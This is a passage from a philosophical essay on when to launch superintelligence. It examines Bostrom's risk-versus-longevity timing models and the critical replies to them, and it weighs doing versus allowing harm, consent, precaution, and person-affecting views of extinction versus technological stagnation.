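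| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

If superintelligence adds only twenty years to each life, the limit falls to about 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing that reaches nearly everybody. Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative estimate because AI might also prevent accidents and infections. Someone who expects ordinary medical progress should start from the first row.

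The model also assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have no chance of a very long life. Several readers objected that other research might defeat ageing. If s is the chance that this research succeeds in time and gives people the same 1,400 years, the limit becomes 97% × (1 − s), or 49% when s is 50%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer waits worthwhile for existing people, but said it had been slow so far.

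### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose this research cuts the risk by a constant proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. Meanwhile people go on dying, at 2.5% a year if the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom's formulas imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is nearly the same as the earlier rule for weighing the danger of waiting against the danger of a new technology, with ordinary death in place of extinction. In the earlier example, where research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should have waited for the risk to fall from 10% to 2%. If they care only about themselves, they should launch once the risk is below 19%, so they have no reason to wait when it starts at 10%.

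Faster research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 50%, if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people alive today would die before the risk fell appreciably. The best wait is about 9 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year, 4 years if it removes half, and under 2 years if it removes 90%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. With a starting risk of 99% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 35 years.

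Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. The next table shows the results for a starting risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column applies the same assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best wait | Risk at launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never |
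|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| Extra life is worth less the more one has | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

Discounting adds only two years to the wait, but it more than halves the limit in the last column. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so success less than doubles the value of a life, instead of multiplying it by 35 as it does without discounting.

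A better life after success shortens the wait, but only up to a point. On the same assumptions about research and discounting, people should keep waiting while the risk is above 34% even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because only their chance of reaching it would then matter. If life would improve enough, discounting makes people hurry instead of wait, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

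The last refinement allows for caution. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He therefore raises the value of a life, measured in discounted and quality-adjusted years, to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. Somebody with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a bet with a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years and a 40% chance of death. Most people would presumably refuse that too. If they would insist on at least a 90% chance of success, the figure in the last row falls from 61% to about 18%. As in Jones's model of growth and extinction, the answer depends heavily on how quickly additional benefits diminish in value.

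The constant death rate of 2.5% a year also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It implies that some 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The rate will rise as people now alive grow older, but it won't reach 2.5% for decades. With a constant 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the first row is about twenty years instead of nine, and the best wait for an ageing population is somewhere in between.

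### A pause after the system exists

Bostrom expects a burst of research progress once engineers have a system they could deploy, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. In a typical scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would fall to 35% in under four months and to 26% after 1.3 years, but would take another five years to reach 20%.

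The best pause usually ends when one of these phases ends. If the system already existed, the best pause would last 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

Because so much of the progress comes at the end, reaching that stage sooner can be best. Suppose the system would normally take twenty years to build and safety research would cut the risk by 5% a year until then. At a starting risk of 50%, existing people would do best to get the system at once, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of 26%. One more year of research before getting the system would raise the chance of success only from 74% to about 75%, while 2.5% of people would die in that year. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But in his models, if the system is five years away and the starting risk is 95%, existing people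 would do best to build it no faster than planned and then wait another five years.

Changes in ordinary mortality can matter as much as safety research. If people knew that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting fifty years would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten does now. But if systems just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered diseases more likely, more people would die during a long pause. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be for the worse.

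In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk could have any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so it averages 50%. Engineers test the system repeatedly as research progresses, and its chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. Before research has changed these figures, a single pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. People should therefore decide when to launch using a rule that depends on the results, rather than fix a date in advance. This is another example of the option value of waiting, and Bostrom points out that it disappears if those in charge won't act on the results. It also disappears if a dangerous system can reliably pass.

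### Whose lives?

A single launch date can't suit everybody. In the simplest model, with a starting risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. People who are poor or in pain also have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

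Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor should get extra weight. By his account, poorer people can expect to die sooner on average even though poor countries have younger populations, because the difference in age doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives.

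It is less clear how age itself should count. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch if that means the old, who have few years left, but a later one if it means the young, who have lived less so far. To test the second view, Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less so far.

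Another view is that years of life after about seventy add little value. This would undermine much of the case for hurrying. A thirty-year-old who expected to reach seventy anyway would gain little from living longer, so they should take a risk only for a better life, and they could lose forty years if the launch failed. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would then be much later, but he thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would value a thousandth year as much as an eighty-first.

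People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a grandson might accept an earlier one for his grandmother's sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom leaves an analysis from the impersonal view for future work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He says his results do not by themselves support any policy, partly because nobody can just choose the date. A badly planned pause might push the work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up until progress resumed with a dangerous jump. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, since such a pause ends when a competitor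 catches up.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. He regards the paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence and calls the passage that limits its scope a kind of "deniability clause". He complains that Bostrom can publish a calculation that favours haste and then tell critics he was only exploring what one moral view implies. He also criticises Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future generations, because he thinks a premature launch might kill everybody before the second analysis appears.

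Replying to similar complaints from other readers, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible, mixed view, or deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" where delegates for different theories bargain. Philosophers often study one element of a problem at a time, and his earlier papers did this with the impersonal view. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about presentation. In the paper's conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification, and the analogy is apt only if the patient's own survival is all that matters.

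A reader found a harsh test of the view in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. The simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost anyone would find the certain deaths monstrous. Yet they would leave about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, so someone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse.

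Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology continue, even if the expected results are the same. He also noted that some egalitarians object to a lottery that gives everyone equal chances, because its results are still very unequal. The reader pointed out that the refined models are open to the same comparison. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32%. Bostrom's other two replies give reasons to object to the lottery but not to the gamble. But they don't answer the point about future generations, which only someone who already accepts the person-affecting view can set aside.

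The same reader showed that a little concern for the future changes the answer a good deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would launch in nearly twenty years instead of about nine. The risk at launch would then be 6% instead of 19%. The reduction is this large because life expectancy falls slowly at first when people wait past the best date.

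The reader's suggestion that the model might imply waiting for ever is less convincing. If people who count only the living should wait three years now, he asked, won't those alive next year also decide to wait three years? In the basic model they won't, because a year of research will have lowered the risk and brought them a year closer to the launch threshold. But Bostrom warns of a related danger, that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to want a delay of decades, each new group may put off the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

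Other critics objected that the models count how long and how well people live but leave out most of what they want. Many people want happy lives for their children, a world that continues after them and a society they understand. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to a thousand. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

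Bostrom replied to the critics that AI might help people understand their world, and that a preference for humanity's survival belongs in the analysis he had postponed. He answered the point about a patient's right to refuse surgery by saying that we can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. But if most people would refuse the operation after hearing the odds, it is hard to see how a calculation that leaves out their reasons shows what is good for them.

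The strength of those reasons is partly a factual question. One critic argued that governments plan for people not yet conceived when they regulate nuclear waste or the climate. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and may even leave later generations worse off by running up debts. Both may be right, since someone can care much less about future people than about living ones and still think it terrible for humanity to end. In these models, a disease that made everyone infertile but left them otherwise healthy and happy would count as no loss. Even those who doubt that creating new people adds value may think that conclusion is wrong.

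### Urgent, but no longer astronomical

The symmetry claim about size can still hold if only people alive today count, though for different reasons. Without the technology, they have F = 40 years left. The technology would add T = 1,360 years if it arrived in time and worked, which has probability p. Losing it for good would therefore take away pT expected years, while extinction would take away F + pT. The loss is nearly as bad as extinction when pT/(F + pT), the ratio used earlier for humanity as a whole, is close to 1.

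| Chance that people now alive will benefit | Loss relative to extinction, if the gain is 1,360 years | Loss relative to extinction, if the gain is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

So people who expect AI to cure ageing soon can call losing that cure comparable to extinction without counting future people. But the comparison depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, the top left figure falls from 94% to 28%, or to 56% if life afterwards is twice as good.

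Both losses become enormously smaller. Eight billion people who each lived for 1,400 years would live a total of about 10¹³ years, while Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life. Assuming no radical life extension, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million people in expectation, a little more than die in an ordinary year.

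Delay also matters far more relative to safety. If success means 1,400 years of life, reducing the risk from 20% to 19% justifies a delay of about six months at the model's death rate, or nearly two years at the actual one. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years for the same reduction. A hundred-year moratorium is almost as bad as a permanent ban, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended. But nobody alive today loses anything if humanity gives up a technology that was two hundred years away, even if humanity then never leaves the Earth.

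## Is causing a catastrophe worse than withholding a benefit?

Most people would reject the symmetry claim about duty, because the laboratory that releases a lethal organism seems to act far worse than the parliament that votes down a research budget, even if the loss is just as great. They can argue that the laboratory does harm, while the parliament at most allows it. They can also argue that the laboratory makes people worse off, rather than failing to make them better off, and that nobody agreed to the danger from the organism. These reasons usually go together, but they don't always apply in the same way to a developer who risks extinction and a regulator who blocks a cure.

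### Killing and letting die

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, separates negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties to help. Most people let strangers in distant countries starve. Foot thinks there is surely something wrong with them for doing so, but that sending the strangers poisoned food would be far worse. She argues that people generally have a stricter duty not to injure others than to help them.

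Her distinction explains why people judge similar-looking cases differently. Nearly everyone thinks the driver of a runaway tram should steer it away from five workers and towards one. Nearly everyone also thinks a judge shouldn't frame and execute an innocent man, even if that is the only way to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Both men must choose between one death and five. But the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would have to injure one person in order to help others.

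Foot's hospital case is closer to the developer's situation. Doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but this releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they can't move. They don't want that patient to die, and his death is no use to them. Foot still thinks making the gas is quite different from withholding a scarce drug from one patient to save five others. A developer who risks killing bystanders for a cure can't escape blame just by saying they didn't intend the deaths. Foot says the same of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, though a developer who only risks a disaster is less culpable than merchants who know what will happen.

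The comparison with the hospital isn't exact, because extinction would kill the same people whom the technology might have saved. Foot allows that it may matter whether the victim was already involved in the danger. In another of her cases, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. If his head is inside the cave and he will drown anyway, she thinks they may blast him out. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery relies on the similar thought that everybody now alive will die eventually. But most people have decades left, rather than minutes like the fat man, and humanity as a whole may not be dying.

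Developers can't always avoid responsibility by doing nothing, either. Warren Quinn, a later defender of the distinction, treated an omission as equivalent to an act when a person stands by because they want something that will happen only if they don't intervene. An executive who could switch off a dangerous system but leaves it running for what it will produce seems to fit this description.

### Harms and missed benefits

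The difference between doing and allowing doesn't explain all our moral judgements about harm. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss another of Foot's cases, in which you are driving a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. The only quick route is a narrow path, and somebody on it can't get out of the way. Most people think it would be wrong to drive on. Killing one person may be worse than letting five die, but driving on would also mean actively saving the five. Following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that common sense also needs the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

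A developer who goes ahead is like the jeep driver, since the same act may kill people or save them. We can ask how much difference the extra weight on harm would make. Suppose that only people now alive count, that each has 40 years left, and that a technology will either kill everybody at once, with probability x, or add G years to each life. If a harm counts w times as much as an equal benefit, the developer may go ahead when

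(1 − x) × G > w × 40x

which means that x must be below G/(G + 40w).

| Weight of a harm relative to an equal benefit | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 1,360 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.05% |

Someone who thinks harms matter ten times as much as benefits should still accept a 77% risk of extinction for the larger gain. Most people who object to the gamble would presumably find a 77% risk as unacceptable as a 97% risk.

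Extra weight on harm makes even less difference on an impersonal view. Extinction would take about 3 × 10¹¹ years of life from people now alive. Even if that loss counted a thousand times over, it would be negligible beside Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of life in space, which stagnation would forfeit too. Nearly all of the years in space belong to people who would never exist, so it is hard to see how extinction could harm them. The duty not to harm therefore breaks the symmetry only if it limits what one person may do to another, however much good would follow. Most people think of killing a patient for his organs in this way, without first asking how many others need a transplant.

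Whether somebody suffers a harm or misses a benefit also depends on the starting point. A regulator who withdraws a drug that patients already take seems to harm them, while one who refuses to license the same drug seems only to deny them a benefit, although equally many people may die. "Lost benefits" can also mean different things. Without a cure for cancer, people go on dying of it, whereas without better memories they go on living as they do now. Much of what a comfortable plateau would lack is closer to better memories than to a cure for cancer.

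### Risks that nobody agreed to

In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin described a rich man who flies over a neighbouring island, where people are already comfortable, and drops pieces of gold. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one piece breaks a man's arm. Even if the gold is worth more to him than an unbroken arm, he can complain that nobody asked him. A rescuer, however, may break an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of a burning car. Shiffrin explains the difference by arguing that people may sometimes harm someone without his consent to save him from a greater harm, but not merely to give him something extra.

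By this standard, the purpose of a risky technology matters a great deal. A developer who endangers people to make them richer is like the man in the plane, while one who hopes to cure a fatal disease is more like the rescuer. But the rescuer acts without consent because the victim can't answer, whereas most people can say whether they want their lives gambled with. One way to ask them is to require, as Häggström does, that a developer first win the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

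Nobody can insist on unanimous consent to every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and the usual defence is that everyone benefits from a world in which people may drive. A developer could make the same defence if the technology improved everybody's prospects. But somebody with sixty years left stands to lose much more than somebody with ten, and some people care more about the survival of humanity than about living longer themselves. People also cannot opt out of extinction in the way that they can reduce their exposure to traffic.

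Consent is sometimes a reason to allow a risk. If a dying patient accepts the dangers of an experimental drug that threatens nobody else, a regulator who forbids it overrides the consent of the only person at risk. But the patient cannot consent on behalf of others if the drug could start a pandemic.

### A ban is also an act

A regulator that bans a cure stops people from doing something, although it is natural to think of the developer as acting and the regulator as holding back. Foot describes two main ways of allowing something to happen: failing to intervene in a process already under way, and removing an obstacle that was holding a process back. The ban is neither of these, because it puts an obstacle between people who need help and people who would have given it. Foot describes negative duties as duties of non-interference, and the ban is a clear case of interference.

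The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't always favour caution, because blocking a benefit can be closer to doing harm than to allowing it. Suppose a swimmer is drowning. A passer-by who walks on lets her die, but one who holds the lifeguard back does something much closer to killing her. A parliament that refuses to pay for medical research is like the first passer-by, while a regulator who forbids a company to sell a safe, finished cure is like the second.

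Elizabeth Anscombe reached a related conclusion in a reply to Foot. Suppose one patient needs all of a scarce drug, while five others could each survive on a fifth of it. Foot thought the doctor must save the five. Anscombe thought that a doctor who gave it all to the one would wrong nobody, since the drug had met a real need, but that a doctor who gave it to nobody would wrong all six. If she is right, a government that spends money on detecting asteroids instead of curing cancer doesn't wrong cancer patients, though it would if it left a finished cure unused.

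The harm that a ban prevents can justify it. Suppose a police officer stops the jeep on its way to the beach, and the five people it would have rescued drown. The driver had no right to run over the person on the path, so most people would say the officer acted rightly. If the chance of hitting anybody had been one in a million, the officer should have let the jeep through. Similarly, a regulator who blocks a cure needs to show that developing it would put others in enough danger, and it isn't sufficient that the regulator would feel responsible if something went wrong.

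Foot says that people have a stricter duty to refrain from injuring others than to prevent third parties from doing so, but that the duty to prevent injury is still very strict. A regulator who licenses a dangerous technology only fails to prevent an injury, so the ranking alone would favour a regulator who permits everything. But the public appoints regulators to prevent injury, and stopping a person from endangering others need not wrong that person.

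### Do these distinctions matter in themselves?

Consequentialists hold that the outcomes of an action fully determine its moral value, as Rhys Southan puts it in a *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute. They can accept a rule against doing harm if it has good results, but they deny that harming is worse in itself than withholding a benefit. So if extinction and stagnation would cause equally large losses, the reasons to prevent them are equally strong, apart from differences in probability and cost.

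Consequentialists can point out that letting someone die is sometimes just as bad as killing. Foot agrees that a man can murder his child by starvation as surely as by poison. But a parent has a special duty to feed a child, and that duty can make letting the child die as bad as killing, even if the difference matters in other cases. Consequentialists also have to explain why doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, but may not kill a healthy man to make a serum that would save five. They can say that people would stop trusting hospitals. That is true, but it seems to miss what is wrong with killing him, which would be just as wrong if nobody found out.

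The consequentialist case is stronger when the stakes are enormous. Foot doesn't claim that injuring one person to help others is wrong however great the benefit, and she treats what people would be prepared to do if a great many lives were involved as a separate question. Someone who accepts her distinction could therefore tolerate some risk of extinction to avoid losing a vast future. But they should do so only if the risk is necessary, and it usually isn't if people could develop the same technology later and more safely.

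Some people suspect that the distinctions are merely a prejudice in favour of how things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, imagine a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Anyone who thinks this would be bad should say whether making people less intelligent would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level happens to be about right, since few of the possible levels could be the best. Bostrom and Ord don't say this is impossible, but they put the burden of proof on those who prefer things as they are.

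The test makes it harder to be complacent about the plateau. Hardly anyone would want to shorten every life by forty years, so those who see no loss in never lengthening lives by forty years need to explain why current lifespans happen to be about right. They might argue that longer lives would entrench dictators or strain resources, and these may be good reasons. But if they can only say that people have always lived this long, status quo bias probably explains their view.

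The reversal test supports the claim about duty much less. Suppose a thief takes £1,000 from you, and a rich stranger decides not to give you £1,000. You can blame the thief more because the money was yours, without believing that your bank balance was ideal. Similarly, somebody can think that forty extra years would be very good and still object to a developer who stakes the years other people already have. This objection does treat what people already have as special, but the reason is that they have a claim to their own lives, not that those lives are already as good as they should be.

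### When every errand becomes a killing

MacAskill and Mogensen raise a more serious difficulty for strict duties not to harm. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change who is born, just as helping Greaves's stranger across the road can. Some of the new people will cause fatal car crashes, and others will replace people who would have caused them. Over the centuries, the drive may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

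Nobody can foresee which effects will predominate, so a consequentialist can treat them as cancelling out, but someone who gives harm extra weight can't. Suppose the drive causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and that killing a person counts twice as much as saving one. The reasons against driving then outweigh the reasons for it by the equivalent of 1,000 lives saved, and a pint of milk is far too small a benefit to make up the difference. The same reasoning would forbid nearly every action and imply that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and counts against the principles that lead to it.

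They support the argument with an example about magical dice. Each roll earns you a dollar and is about as likely to save a life as to end one. On the usual view of harm, you shouldn't roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. They say driving to the shop is much the same.

One way out is to give the good that people do the same extra weight as the harm they do, so that the two cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with another example. You can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly hand it over, so being the one who helps has no special importance. Similarly, developers who hurry because they want to be the ones who provide a cure have no moral reason to get there first if a more careful rival would provide it to more people.

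The best defence seems to be asking what each person could object to beforehand. As far as anyone can tell, your drive to the shop doesn't change anyone's chance of survival, so nobody has more reason to complain about it than to be grateful for it. An engineer who starts a system with a known chance of killing everyone adds a particular danger to each person's life, and has to justify it to them. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a defence of this general kind, along with the claim that unforeseeable effects don't matter at all, and find neither very plausible. One gap in this defence is that people who will exist only because of the drive have no earlier chance of survival to compare. But it accounts for a difference between driving to the shop and risking extinction that the paralysis argument leaves out.

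Southan's *Summary* mentions another possible reply, which is that people can't escape these chains of cause and effect by sitting still. A person who stops moving will alarm their relatives and may cause an ambulance to hold up traffic. MacAskill and Mogensen are sceptical of this reply. In any case, the paralysis argument gives no special support to bans, because legislators who halt a technology affect who is born at least as much as a driver does.

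Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) say in the published version of *The paralysis argument* that the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty of beneficence, focused on the long term. People can escape paralysis by doing things they have reason to think will improve the distant future. This would bring the duty to provide benefits closer in strength to the duty not to harm, which gives some support to the symmetry claim about duty. But the duty of beneficence would cover preventing extinction as well as developing technology, so it doesn't require anyone to take large risks for the sake of progress.

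### Precaution on both sides

Many laws express a preference for caution through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak one, under which governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) writes that the strongest versions put the burden of proof on people who create potential risks, and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

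Sunstein rejects the strong principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who applied the principle to a new cure would have to block it until the company proved it safe. But blocking it puts patients at risk, so the regulator can't prove that the ban is safe either. People think the principle provides clear guidance only because they look at just one set of dangers.

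In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein says that the strong version of the precautionary principle, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible threats. A defender could reply by limiting it to extinction, so that it forbids only what might end humanity. The ordinary risks of refusing a drug would then no longer count, and the principle would give guidance as long as inaction carried no risk of extinction.

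Inaction may well carry such a risk, because a society that stops developing new technology still has its old weapons. If the principle covers all existential catastrophes, it also forbids a ban that might become permanent, because Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation. Only someone who already thinks stagnation is less serious than extinction can use the principle to favour bans, so it can't show that the symmetry claim is false. When both courses are dangerous, people have to compare the probabilities. It may still be sensible to make developers produce most of the evidence, because they usually know more about their own systems than anyone else.

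### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes furthest in treating a missed benefit as a harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, had people not blocked its development, are "a form of murder". He also calls the precautionary principle deeply immoral and blames it for obstructing nuclear power.

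Andreessen accuses people who prevent AI from existing, rather than everyone who fails to help build it. He therefore relies partly on the sound point that stopping a rescue can be much worse than not attempting one. But he makes no exception for someone who stops a rescue because it would kill other people, as the police officer on the path to the beach does.

Knowingly causing a death by delaying AI doesn't necessarily make someone a murderer. Foot thinks that letting someone die can be murder, and that a person who lets a beggar starve because researchers need a body probably breaches a negative duty. But someone who slows AI to avoid a disaster doesn't want patients to die and has no use for their deaths. Foot also counts the merchants who sold poisonous oil as murderers, although they didn't want anyone to die, but they were trying to earn a living, while the slowdown is meant to save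 lives. Andreessen applies the word "murder" to "any deceleration", but it would better fit a much narrower case, such as an official blocking a cure they knew to be safe in order to protect a rival company's profits.

Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. The first question is weaker than it seems, because a halt to general-purpose AI would also slow medical research if scientists used the same systems. The second is harder for him to answer. If preventing a rescue is murder whatever the motive, then killing people by developing AI too quickly must also be murder. A developer who imposed a 1% risk of extinction would be responsible for 80 million murders in expectation. That is more people than die in an ordinary year, so on a simple count of deaths,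 a year's delay that removed the risk would be worthwhile even if AI would otherwise have abolished death immediately.

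## Do the two failures still match if new lives add no value or suffering weighs more?

Almost all the value we would lose through extinction or stagnation lies in happy lives that would never begin. The symmetry claim about size therefore assumes that the absence of these lives is a loss, and that a vast future would contain enough happiness to make up for its suffering. Many people doubt at least one of these assumptions.

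### The procreation asymmetry

If a couple know that any child they conceive will live briefly and in agony, they have a strong reason not to conceive. But if the child would be happy, few people think this gives them a matching reason to conceive. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this view in the 1960s and 1970s, arguing that we should make people happy but have no moral reason to create happy people. Jeff McMahan later named it the Asymmetry. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) states it as a claim about outcomes: other things being equal, adding a life that isn't worth living makes the world worse, while adding a life that is worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

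Under the asymmetry, uncreated happy lives are not a loss, so Bostrom's 10³⁴ life-years in space no longer count against either stagnation or extinction. But extinction still takes about 3 × 10¹¹ years of life from people now alive and ends everything they were trying to do, while stagnation kills nobody early.

Unlike a view that counts only the living, the asymmetry counts the misery of future people. The philosopher Nils Holtug has argued that the asymmetry therefore favours extinction. Among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, and the happiness of the others would not count in favour of creating anyone.

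Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny. Suppose only one person exists, with a welfare of 5. Adding a second person with a welfare of 1 doesn't make things worse. It would be better still if both had 4, because the total would be higher and they would be equal. So this last outcome can't be worse than the original, even though the first person has dropped from 5 to 4, which means that adding a happy person has cancelled a real loss. John Broome, who thinks this counts against the asymmetry, calls such neutrality "greedy". If happy lives can cancel losses in this way, they may also cancel the misery of a few others, in which case the case for extinction fails.

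But adding happy lives can cancel gains too. Suppose we again start with one person at 5, then raise them to 6 and add a second person at 1. Two people at 5 each would be better than that, but no better than the original, because that outcome only adds a happy person. So the outcome with 6 and 1 can't be better than the original either, even though the first person has gained and the second has a life worth living. The same reasoning threatens the case against extinction. Survival gives the living another forty years each and adds vast numbers of happy people, and if those people cancel the gain, survival is no better than extinction. So anyone who thinks that extinction would be terrible but the plateau would not be needs more than the bare asymmetry, such as an appeal to what we owe to people who already exist.

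### Better people, or the same people for longer

The people on a plateau would be different individuals from those in a mature civilisation, so the plateau makes none of them worse off. On narrow versions of the asymmetry, there is therefore nothing wrong with creating the less happy group. On wide versions, there is still no reason to create anyone, but anyone who is going to create someone has a reason to create the happier person.

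A wide person-affecting view can make stagnation a greater loss than extinction. Suppose that people live at least 10¹⁸ life-years whether or not technology stagnates, and that life with mature technology is ten times as good as life now. Stagnation then loses the equivalent of 9 × 10¹⁸ years of life at today's quality. Extinction takes only 3 × 10¹¹ years from the living, and it leaves no future people whose lives could have been better. A contented plateau would therefore be about thirty million times as bad as killing everyone, which seems absurd. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues that both narrow and wide versions force their supporters to choose between three unattractive conclusions. He suggests that one plausible implication is that governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

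Johann Frick defends the asymmetry but still thinks people should ensure humanity's survival. As Mogensen explains, Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unusual intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that people who recognise something's value will want it to last. This fits the common wish for humanity to last a long time without being as numerous as possible. Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several recent writers also look for reasons to prevent extinction beyond the welfare of future people.

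Frick's view separates the two failures sharply, because a plateau conserves humanity and extinction doesn't. The view might even make a plateau preferable to a good mature future, because someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is may think that descendants with radically different minds and bodies would replace humanity rather than continue it.

Mogensen doubts that the argument from conservation is that strong. The new happy lives might cancel the value of conserving humanity, just as they cancelled the gain in the example. Humanity may also be a poor candidate for conservation, since people have committed atrocities and driven many other species extinct. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended.

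Critical-level utilitarianism partly captures the asymmetry without treating happy lives as neutral. A life adds its welfare minus a fixed positive level c, so adding one person at 10 and another at −10 makes the world worse by 2c. If lives on the plateau had a welfare of 10 and c were 12, each would subtract 2, and the plateau would be worse than extinction. A mature civilisation with lives at 100 would still be excellent. This supports the symmetry claim, but only for people who accept that ordinary, fairly contented lives make the world worse.

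### More people, more suffering

Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this leads to negative utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. J. J. C. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen points out that killing only humans might not be enough, because other animals would go on suffering. He says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, although many accept that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness.

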